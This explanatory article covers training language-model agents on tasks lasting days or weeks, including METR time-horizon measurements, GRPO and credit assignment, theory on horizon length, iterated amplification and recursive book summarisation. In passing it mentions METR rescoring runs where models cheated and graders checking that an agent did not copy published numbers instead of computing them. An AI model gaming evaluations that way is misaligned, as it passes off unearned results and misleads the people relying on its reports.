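# Training AI systems on tasks that take days or weeks: splitting the work, grading it and assigning credit

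## What is a long-horizon task, and what does training on one require?

A long-horizon task takes many decisions to finish, with later decisions depending on earlier ones. Examples include debugging a large program and running a scientific study. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude first proved useful on work that takes a person a few minutes. Their developers now also train them as agents, which act repeatedly through tools such as a command line or a web browser until a job is done. Some of these jobs would take a skilled person days or weeks. Training a model for them is hard because it requires repeated attempts and feedback. When one attempt amounts to two weeks of work, attempts are expensive to run, grading is slow, and it is unclear which of perhaps several thousand actions made the result good or bad.

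An agent might be asked to reproduce the results of a research paper, a task that would take a skilled person two working weeks, or 80 hours. It gets the paper and the dataset but none of the original code, so it has to write the code, run the experiments and hand in numbers that somebody can compare with the published ones. The agent's own working time is a separate measure, and on tasks that agents complete successfully they are typically several times faster than people, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

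Researchers also count length in steps, where a step is usually one turn, meaning the model's response and whatever the environment sends back. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions between the starting state and completion. The survey treats this number as a property of the task, but in practice it also depends partly on the agent. An agent that writes a whole program in one action uses fewer steps than one that edits it line by line. Measuring length by the time a person would need avoids this problem, but people work at different speeds.

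The extent to which decisions depend on earlier ones matters as much as the task's total length, whichever unit is used to measure it. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. The steps of the paper reproduction mostly depend on each other in this way. A mistake in preparing the data on day two can surface as a wrong number on day nine, though some of the experiments could run side by side.

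### Task length, context length and memory

Chen and colleagues point out that a task's horizon, a model's context length and its long-term memory can all vary independently, although people often use "long-horizon" and "long-context" interchangeably. Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Long-term memory means that information from one step or working session is still available in a later one. An agent can finish a long task with a short context if the software around it keeps summarising what has happened so far. A model with an enormous context has no long-term memory if each session starts with no information from earlier ones. A chatbot that stores its users' preferences has memory even if it never works on a long task.

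The software that does the summarising is called the harness, or scaffold. It also runs the tools, stores notes, retries failed commands and controls what the model sees at each turn. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, which makes it harder to tell what training has achieved. Suppose the agent reproducing the paper decides on day three how to split the data, and the harness drops that decision from its summary on day five. The run may fail even though the model chose well every time, given what it could see. A longer context might have prevented that failure, but it would not have taught the model which experiment to run first.

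### How long a task current systems can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure. The paper that introduced it, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times per task, rescores runs in which the model cheated, and fits a curve that relates success to human time. In simplified form the curve is

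P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. If β is 1, the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is a quarter of h.

A model's success rate can vary a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest.

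The estimates have risen quickly. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 was at around 110 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails to set an upper bound on its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the suite. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, reached roughly 16 hours, according to the newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR warned at the time: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The two-week reproduction is five times as long as that limit.

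*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a further round of METR evaluations, published in November 2026. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

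The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans in METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Treating equal ratios of human time as equal progress is also a problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

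A larger gap lies between METR's tasks and ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained, a program can check most of the answers, and the people whose times define the tasks' lengths came to them without background, like a new hire or a freelancer. Figures from inside AI companies look considerably worse. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research assignments that take a human two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam calculates from such data that agents reach 80% reliability on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google.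 He reads METR's chart as giving Mythos Preview 4 hours at the same reliability.

The two sets of numbers don't measure exactly the same thing, since an insider who knows the codebase finishes a job faster than METR's newcomers would. Naam allows for this difference to explain up to a tenfold gap, but still finds a larger one. Length can't be the whole explanation either. In OpenAI's figures, success drops only from 46% to 35% when the assignments double in length, yet it varies from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. Training on long tasks will have to address vague instructions and unfamiliar kinds of work as well as duration.

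### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and so to each action it could write out. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives probabilities to actions. In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts a task and the harness records the trajectory, which is what the policy saw, what it did and what came back. A program, a person or another model then gives the attempt a score, called the reward. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions leading to high rewards become more probable. The updated policy makes the next round of attempts.

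The main alternative, supervised fine-tuning, needs no attempts. A person or a stronger model does the work, somebody records it, and training makes the recorded actions more probable. Write s_t for everything the model has seen up to step t, a_t for the action at that step, and π(a_t | s_t) for the probability that the policy gives to it. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to increase

Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t)

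over the recorded actions. Reinforcement learning, in its simplest form, increases

Σ_t A_t · log π(a_t | s_t)

over actions that the policy took itself. A_t is the advantage: how much better the action was than what the policy would achieve on average from the same state. A positive advantage makes an action more probable and a negative one makes it less so. In effect, supervised fine-tuning gives every recorded action a weight of one. This works well if the record is good throughout. For the paper reproduction, somebody would have to record two weeks of competent work, ideally with the wrong turns and how the person got out of them, because a policy that has only seen smooth progress has no example to follow after its own first mistake.

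Reinforcement learning needs no such record, but it needs a way to set A_t. An outcome reward scores only the final result, while a process reward scores individual steps. Either can come from a test program, a person or an AI grader. For work without a single right answer, the grader often uses a rubric, which is a list or tree of separately checkable criteria, usually with weights. A reward based on a rubric can still be an outcome reward. If the grader applies fifty criteria to the finished report and adds up the points, the agent still receives one number at the end, though that number is more informative than pass or fail.

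Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to turn such numbers into advantages. The policy attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's reward r_i is compared with the average of its own group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose four attempts at reproducing the paper score 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.80 on a rubric that runs from 0 to 1. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is about 0.19, so the advantages are roughly −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Training then makes the actions in the fourth attempt more probable and those in the first two less probable, with a limit on how much one update can change the policy. The method is appealing because it uses the group's average as the expected score, so it doesn't require training a second model to predict one. But in the basic method, every action in an attempt gets the same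 advantage. And if all four attempts score the same, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the comparison.

### What the two-week task needs

Before training can start, somebody has to build the task. The agent needs the paper, the data, a computer with the right software, a budget for running experiments, and a statement of what counts as finished. Every attempt has to begin from the same state, or the group comparison would partly measure differences in the setup. This quickly becomes expensive, because four attempts at this task represent work that would take a skilled person 320 hours, and a model that trains on a single paper may learn little that carries over to the next.

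Then the attempts need a grade. A rubric for the reproduction might give 10% of the points for preparing the data correctly, 40% for implementing the method, 20% for running the right experiments and 30% for results that match the published ones within a stated tolerance, with each part split into smaller checks. Whoever sets these weights has to judge how much each part matters. If all the points depended on the final numbers, an agent that implemented the method faithfully but ran out of computing budget would score zero, the same as one that did nothing. The grader also has to confirm that the agent's code produced the numbers, since an agent could copy them from the paper.

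The last requirement is credit assignment, which means working out how much each step contributed to the result. Suppose that in the attempt that scored 0.80, the agent noticed on day two that the paper's main text and its appendix disagree about how to split the data, and it chose correctly. On day six it ran a long experiment with a wrong setting, and on day eight it found the error and fixed it. Basic GRPO gives all of these actions an advantage of +1.60, including the wasted experiment. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) treats credit assignment as the core bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models, one that worsens as trajectories become more complex.

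### Ways around long-term credit assignment

In the classical version of the problem, the learner takes a long series of actions, finds out only at the end whether things went well, and has to work backwards to the actions responsible. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has sketched several ways to avoid having to do that:

- People or other AI systems say which actions were useful. They can do this by giving rewards throughout the task, as in earlier work that trained models to summarise whole books from human feedback.
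- People or AI systems supervise the reasoning directly and leave the outcome aside.
- The developers don't bother with credit at all. They train the model only to predict data on some hard task, in the hope that predicting well forces it to acquire the methods people use to plan. Shah's argument for this option is that people's own long-term planning doesn't work by trial and error either.

He also thought it plausible that powerful AI would not need long-term reasoning, depending on how one defines the terms.

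The first two options replace a calculation with a judgement. A person or a model has to recognise on day two that the agent read the appendix correctly, without waiting until day nine for confirmation. That seems feasible for a choice about splitting data. It is much less clear for a choice between two research directions, where an expert might not know the answer either. Prediction alone needs no judge, but it rests on a guess about what a model must learn to predict well, and developers have not relied on it alone. Reinforcement learning drove the recent gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America, and in both fields a program can check the answer.

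## Why does a single reward at the end teach less as tasks get longer?

Basic GRPO gives the wasted experiment on day six the same advantage as the good decision on day two. The reason lies in the mathematics of learning from one final reward. Call a trajectory τ, its number of steps H and its reward R(τ). Training adjusts the policy's weights to increase the expected reward

J = Σ_τ P(τ) · R(τ)

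where P(τ) is the probability that the policy produces that trajectory. P(τ) is a long product: the probability the policy gave to each action, times the probability that the environment replied as it did. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The environment's replies don't depend on the weights, so their terms drop out. This leaves the policy gradient:

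∇J = E[ R(τ) · Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Each term in the sum is the direction to move the weights to make action a_t more probable. R(τ) does not depend on t, so it multiplies the term for every action in the trajectory by the same amount, whether the action was right or wrong.

Practical methods subtract a baseline from R(τ), which makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) subtract the average reward of the other attempts at the same task. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, but they found that leaving this step out worked better. Both versions still give every action in an attempt the same weight.

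The method is still correct on average. Over enough attempts, helpful actions appear more often in the successful ones, and undeserved credit and blame cancel out. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments. They used only 24 scenarios, with up to 40 interactions per attempt and a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. The model beat OpenAI's much larger o1 by 9 percentage points. It learned to consult the documentation about 60% more often and gave up after a failed call about a third as often as before. Habits like these come up in nearly every attempt, so training reinforces a good one many times, a little each time. A decision that comes up once in one task, such as the choice between a paper's main text and its appendix, doesn't get that repetition.

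### How the noise grows

Suppose a task has H steps, the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, and its score is the share of steps it got right. Getting one particular step right adds 1/H to the score, while luck on the other steps moves the score by a standard deviation of about √(0.09/H). With 100 steps, the effect is 0.01 and the noise is 0.03. With 10,000 steps, they are 0.0001 and 0.003. The effect has shrunk from a third of the noise to a thirtieth, so training needs about a hundred times as many attempts to detect it equally well. In this simple case, the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the number of steps.

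Real tasks needn't follow that rule. *From Reasoning to Agentic* points out that the variance of the gradient also depends on the baseline, on how the updates for different actions are correlated and on which trajectories the policy produces, so no multiplier based on length alone applies to every task. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) goes further, claiming that the same action can lead to different final rewards in different attempts and that this variance can grow exponentially with the horizon. If the reward is between 0 and 1, this growth has to stop early, because the variance can't exceed 1/4.

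The paper's point about baselines seems more useful. GRPO uses one average score for the whole task as the baseline for every action. By step 500, some attempts are in much better shape than others, so that average is a poor estimate of what the policy would achieve from its current state. An agent that corrupted its data on day three will probably score badly, and training then discourages its sensible actions on day four.

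### When nearly every attempt fails

Partial credit at least gives different attempts different scores, but with a pass-or-fail reward, every attempt at a long task can get the same score. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing a task of H steps is 0.99^H. With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that include both a success and a failure.

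| Steps | Chance of success | Groups of eight with mixed results | Information per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 55% | 0.45 bits |
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 0.95 bits |
| 458 | 1% | 8% | 0.08 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.03% | 0.0007 bits |

At a 1% success rate, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups, and the agent learns nothing from those groups. It would need about 100 attempts on average to get its first success, which for the two-week reproduction amounts to 8,000 hours' worth of skilled work. When one attempt in a group succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the seven failures about −0.38, even if one of those failures went well until its last hour.

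A small gain in reliability makes a large difference here. At 99.93% per step, the agent would complete the 1,000-step task half the time.

The table treats errors as independent and fatal, but real errors are often neither. An agent can go back and fix a mistake, and its reliability can vary with depth in the chain, as *h1* (2025) models. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks also don't look like independent coin flips, since it always passed some tasks and always failed others of similar length. Even when reliability varies with depth, *h1* proves that training directly at full length on a final reward alone needs a batch of attempts that grows exponentially with the horizon.

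*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) shows the signal fading in practice, on Sudoku puzzles that need at least 5, 10 or 15 moves. It maps how the reward changes when the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model are changed slightly. On longer puzzles, the reward is lower and varies less, so there is less to distinguish a good change from a bad one. Agents trained with a version of GRPO also accumulated unnecessary turns during training. One would expect this if every move in a solved puzzle earns the same credit, although other causes are possible.

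Sparse feedback can also lead agents to settle into repetitive, safe behaviour. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes this "echo trap" in an earlier system named RAGEN, but treats it as a failure seen in one study and does not generalise from it.

### Information per hour of training

The last column of the table comes from information theory. An outcome that occurs with probability p carries, on average,

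−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. That comes to one bit at a 50% success rate and about 0.08 bits at 1%, whether the attempt took a minute or a month.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford uses this limit to compare reinforcement learning with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token in pre-training provides at most about 16 bits of information. Ord estimates that the figure is about 3 bits for most of the process, once the model can guess most of the text. In reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the model might write more than 10,000 tokens before receiving a single pass or fail, which works out to less than 0.0001 bits per token.

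The gap is wider for agents. METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined. Ord guessed that about a million output tokens would be typical for a task that takes a person an hour and a half. One bit per million tokens is on the order of a millionth of the information that pre-training provides for the same amount of computing. The writer Steve Newman, whom Ord quotes, pointed out that an agent training on month-long projects would get a single bit for each month of work.

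Ord calls these figures upper limits. A model may not absorb all the information in pre-training data, and some of it is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded, however, is nearly always useful. A graded score could carry more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

He suggests that reinforcement learning has still worked so well because it teaches narrow skills in depth, while pre-training teaches broadly. If so, developers should see fewer unplanned abilities appear as they shift effort towards reinforcement learning. His information figures alone don't establish this hypothesis.

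There are good reasons not to treat the bit count as a measure of progress. One pass or fail slightly adjusts hundreds of decisions, and the same kinds of decision recur across tasks, so a tiny amount of evidence about each can add up to a general habit, as in AppWorld. A fixed penalty, even a factor of a million, would also make each gain take more training without making returns diminish any faster. Returns keep getting worse only if the penalty grows, which it does if developers keep moving to longer tasks with one reward each.

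Ord's related paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, tries to measure the returns directly. He estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computing when the model is used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin, and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. Both objections weaken the forecast more than they weaken the arithmetic about how much information a single pass or fail can convey.

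The basic method learns little from the environment's feedback, such as error messages and test results. The agent uses this feedback to choose its next action, but the policy gradient is computed only over the tokens the model wrote. Two weeks of feedback therefore affect the weights only through the actions that followed and the final score.

### Computing, waiting and finding tasks

Information per token accounts only for compute, and a longer turn limit can use more compute without increasing reward. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) compared limits of 15 and 50 turns and found that, past a plateau, extra turns did not measurably increase reward, while the compute used per training step kept rising linearly. Adjusting the limit during training used 25% fewer tokens per step around the middle of the run.

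*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents for online research, reports that when 75 turns were available from the start, early attempts often continued long after the policy had gone off course. The extra turns use compute and add poor actions to the record that training has to learn from.

Elapsed time is a separate constraint that more computers don't remove. A developer can run a thousand attempts in parallel, but the steps within each attempt still have to happen in order. Suppose an agent takes ten hours to do the two-week reproduction, and training needs 200 successive updates, each based on fresh attempts. That takes 2,000 hours, or nearly 12 weeks, however many machines are available.

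Developers can shorten the wait by reusing attempts, as Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do, or by starting new ones before the old ones finish. But the policy then learns from actions that an older version of itself chose, so the training method has to limit how far the two versions drift apart. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with short time limits and extends them in stages.

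The supply of tasks is a third limit, and faster chips or waiting longer won't fix it. A task that takes two weeks to do may take an expert a long time to write and check. It is also useful for only part of training, because the model fails every attempt if it gets the task too early and succeeds every time if it gets it too late. Liu and colleagues generate tasks and rubrics automatically from research papers. This addresses the shortage, but the training signal is then only as good as the generated rubrics.

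### What happens when only length changes

Longer tasks usually also involve more kinds of work and vaguer goals, so a failure to learn them might have little to do with credit or exploration. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate length by building tasks with the same decision rules and reasoning structure, varying only the number of actions needed to finish. In Sudoku, the longer puzzles had more empty cells, according to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a machine-written summary of the study. According to another summary, LabIndex's *horizon length*, the researchers mainly used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and ran further checks on a 4-billion-parameter model and on closed models including GPT-5-mini.

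Length alone made training severely unstable. WisPaper reports that training collapsed on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells, which are far shorter than two weeks of work. This limit is not universal, since the 32-billion-parameter model in AppWorld trained successfully with up to 40 interactions. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to the two problems described above: successful sequences become hard to find, and a failure counts against the correct moves before it.

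Kim and colleagues then shortened the horizon in two ways. They let the agent bundle several actions into one turn, such as filling three Sudoku cells at once, or they rewarded subgoals, such as completing one 3-by-3 block. They report that both methods made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Letting the model choose how many actions to bundle worked better than using a fixed number, according to WisPaper. When the researchers lengthened the horizon again during training, the policy eventually collapsed, according to LabIndex.

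Models trained on the shorter versions also did better on longer ones at test time. *The Hidden Wall* reports success on puzzles with 45 empty cells after training on puzzles with 20 to 30. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already named this effect and defined it as improving on distant goals after training only on nearby ones. Compounding helps explain it, since raising accuracy per cell from 95% to 99% would lift success on 45 cells from about 10% to 64%, even if the model had never seen a 45-cell puzzle. The gain doesn't extend to reasoning the model hasn't learned, and WisPaper notes that agents struggled when a puzzle required a new solving technique.

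The controlled comparison is good evidence that length alone can break training. The remedies are harder to interpret. Subgoals both shorten the horizon and add rewards along the way, so either change could explain their success. Bundling actions keeps the single final reward and reduces the number of turns, but the model still has to work out every cell. Sudoku also has fixed rules and an answer that a program can check, which makes it a much cleaner setting than the paper reproduction.

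Results on realistic websites are more mixed. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web agents to imitate their own successful attempts, with limits of 5, 10 and 20 turns. At 20 turns, credit was noisier and learning was slower. Yet these agents did better on a content-management site that required exploration, while on a simpler forum site the limit made little difference. A shorter limit helps only if the agent can still finish the task within it.

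### Whether length has to make learning harder

Some theoretical results suggest that a long horizon need not be a problem. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) disproved a 2018 conjecture that the number of attempts needed to learn a good policy must grow polynomially with the number of steps, H. With the paper's algorithm, the number of attempts grows only with powers of log H, and log H only quadruples when H goes from 10 to 10,000.

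The proof uses an algorithm that records what happens each time the agent takes an action in a given state. The algorithm can then simulate a different policy by joining records from the states that policy would pass through. A longer attempt supplies more of these records, which offsets the extra difficulty.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a total reward between 0 and 1, which can arrive all at once at the end. But the bound grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of states, and for a language model the state is everything in its context so far. With only two choices at each step, 20 steps allow about a million different histories and 100 steps allow about 10³⁰. Stitching records together is impossible if the agent never returns to the same state. Wang and colleagues list very large state spaces as an open problem, and the computation their algorithm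 needs grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. Their bound is also on the number of attempts, so it doesn't help when a single attempt takes days.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked a narrower question: how much does a learner lose if its records contain only the total reward of each attempt and no rewards for individual steps? They fit a model that assigns a reward to every step so that the steps add up to the recorded totals. For any policy, the error in the value that this model predicts is at most on the order of

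H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / N )

where N is the number of recorded attempts, |R| the number of candidate reward models and δ the allowed probability of failure. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the policy that collected the data did. So outcome rewards are no harder to learn from than process rewards, up to polynomial factors in H.

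Those factors could still be large. To keep the bound on the error constant, N has to grow with H³, so going from 10 steps to 1,000 multiplies the N required by a million. This is an upper bound, and the N needed in practice may be far smaller. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that, for learning to check chains of reasoning, outcome supervision needs about n / ln n times as many examples for a chain of n steps. It reports a measured ratio of 6.7 at 20 steps and predicts about 21.7 at 100. The same formula gives about 145 at 1,000 steps. A ratio of that size is compatible with the theorem by Jia and colleagues, but would still matter a great deal to anyone paying for the attempts.

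Coverage is the more serious difficulty. Suppose the state in a 20-step task depends only on the step number, and the old policy picks the right action half the time. A policy that is always right takes each correct action twice as often, so C is 2. If every history counts as a separate state, the relevant ratio is the one for whole trajectories, which is 2²⁰, or about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for language models treated token by token, coverage of states and actions essentially reduces to coverage of trajectories. Ordinary language-model training therefore falls outside the favourable case in their theorem.

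Week-long work probably lies somewhere between these extremes. Two agents that prepared the data in a different order may end up with the same files, and a neural network can treat similar situations alike even if it hasn't seen the exact text before. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an essay on whether training needs grow with task length, finds the empirical evidence inconclusive even for direct training methods, and notes that a task's horizon length is hard to measure in practice. Developers can also save a lot of training by building on skills from other tasks or starting with easier ones, which is another reason simple estimates for long tasks go wrong. The survey *The Horizon Gap* concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines over long horizons.

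Good coverage also requires attempts that stay on track long enough to reach the later decisions. An agent that ruins its data on day three of every attempt produces no examples of interpreting sound results on day nine. Unless such examples come from elsewhere, such as a person's work, C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing about those later steps.

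## Can people split a long task into steps that can be taught and checked?

A model learns little from the final score of a two-week attempt, so an obvious response is to train it on smaller pieces. Someone then has to choose the pieces, and each must be small enough for a person to do or grade. In 2018, OpenAI researchers developed an influential version of this idea for tasks too large for any person to grade as a whole.

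### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. The results take about ten years to appear, so a model could hardly learn from them by trial and error. It could instead imitate people's snap judgements, but those may be poor. People can do better by splitting the question into smaller ones, such as which design would be more useful and which would cost more. They can then split these further. For instance, to estimate construction costs, they can find comparable projects and work out how this one differs.

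The training method, iterated amplification, repeats four steps:

1. A person receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the model answers the subquestion. The person reads the answer and can ask more.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it gives this combined answer directly when it sees the original question.

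At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only the questions that need no help, and the model learns from those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones the model has learned, and the model learns the harder ones in turn. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the method as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), which is a person answering questions with M's help.

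Each round adds one level of splitting. If every question splits into four, after five levels the model is imitating the result of a tree with 1,024 (4⁵) questions at the bottom, although nobody ever worked through that tree. To save the person's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and this second model produces most of the training data.

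OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states the method's two assumptions. A person must be able to identify the smaller parts that make up a piece of the task, and must be able to do very small pieces without help, such as telling whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

The first experiments tested neither assumption, because they involved no people. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems and wrote a program to do the splitting. In one problem, a fixed rule σ shuffles 64 items, and the model has to say where item x ends up after many shuffles. The program splits this question by halving:

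σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

To find where x is after 40 shuffles, it first asks where x is after 20, and then where an item starting from that position would be after another 20. The problem can be split this way even though each shuffle depends on the one before, because it can ask the second subquestion after getting the answer to the first.

The models learned all five problems almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. The splitting program had to demonstrate its method only 6,000 to 24,000 times per problem, whereas ordinary supervised training needed tens of millions of correct answers, but amplification took about twice as much computing per question. Christiano and colleagues cautioned that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

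Proponents of the method give reasons to expect that people can split long tasks usefully. The split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do even slightly better than one copy, their joint answer is worth imitating. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no office politics. Human organisations lack these advantages and still often outperform individuals. These are reasonable arguments for trying the method, but they assume that somebody can find a split that helps at all.

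### Summarising a book without reading it

Three years later, OpenAI tried a simpler form of the idea on a real task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models from the GPT-3 family to summarise whole books, mostly novels. The books averaged over 100,000 words, but the models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages of about 600 tokens each. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in batches of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book, usually after three rounds of combining. To help the summaries follow on from each other, the model also saw as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

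The program split every book by length alone, so neither people nor the model had to work out which parts belonged together. The model had to learn only one skill, because every task in the tree was to shorten a text.

Training started at the bottom of the tree, with the model summarising only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book. Once those summaries looked good enough, Wu and colleagues also trained it to combine them into one, and later they trained it on every level. The order mattered because the model's own summaries became the input for the level above, so if training had started at the top, labellers would have spent their time judging summaries of incoherent text.

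The labellers provided demonstrations and comparisons. For a demonstration, a labeller wrote a summary, and the model learned to imitate it through supervised fine-tuning. For a comparison, a labeller read two of the model's summaries and chose the better one. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used reinforcement learning to make the summaries score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original policy. Writing a summary took about six and a half minutes, including the time to read the passage, while each comparison took under two minutes when the labeller made three for the same passage. Once the model was reasonably good, comparisons also improved it more than further demonstrations did. Training on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons produced a clearly better model than training on 20,000 demonstrations.

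Splitting the work into a tree of tasks saved the labellers the most time. A labeller needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over fifty times as long as a single task took. To judge a summary of several chapters, a labeller had to read only the dozen or so short summaries that the model had received as input, not the chapters themselves. In the time they spent on about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, the labellers could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books.

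Each summary was a separate task with its own reward, and no reward passed from one level to another. This removed the long-range credit problem, since a labeller could judge each summary within minutes. But the model got no extra reward for keeping a detail that became important 200 pages later.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the models had not seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were far worse than the ones people wrote. Ratings were lower for whole books than for any single level of the tree, because mistakes from every level below carried over into the final summary. Training on all levels did no better than training on the first batch of passages and their combined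 summary. This may be because labellers agreed with each other less when working from confusing summaries.

Some of the errors came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The model saw only that passage and summarized this as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. Wu and colleagues expected similar trouble with mysteries, where the importance of an early detail becomes clear only at the end. A slow build-up of love or resentment could also be lost if each sign of it is too minor to include in a chapter summary. The finished summaries often read like lists of events.

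These results date from a time when no model could hold a novel in its context. Current models can, so they can interpret the request for a hand in light of the whole chapter, and developers no longer need the tree just to get a book through the model. Longer contexts also make it practical for labellers to judge each summary against the book itself, using the lower-level summaries as an aid. Wu and colleagues would have liked to do this in 2021, but the short context was one of the obstacles. Labellers still need some kind of help to grade a summary of a book that takes 12 hours to read.

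### When people see only their own piece

Summarising is unusually easy to split, since nearly any passage can be shortened on its own. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tested people on less regular problems using an approach called factored cognition, which breaks difficult reasoning into small pieces that someone can solve without knowing what the whole problem is. This requirement is much stricter than ordinary division of labour, in which an engineer designing a battery knows that it is for a car. If the pieces meet it, a person can demonstrate or grade each one without studying the rest of the project.

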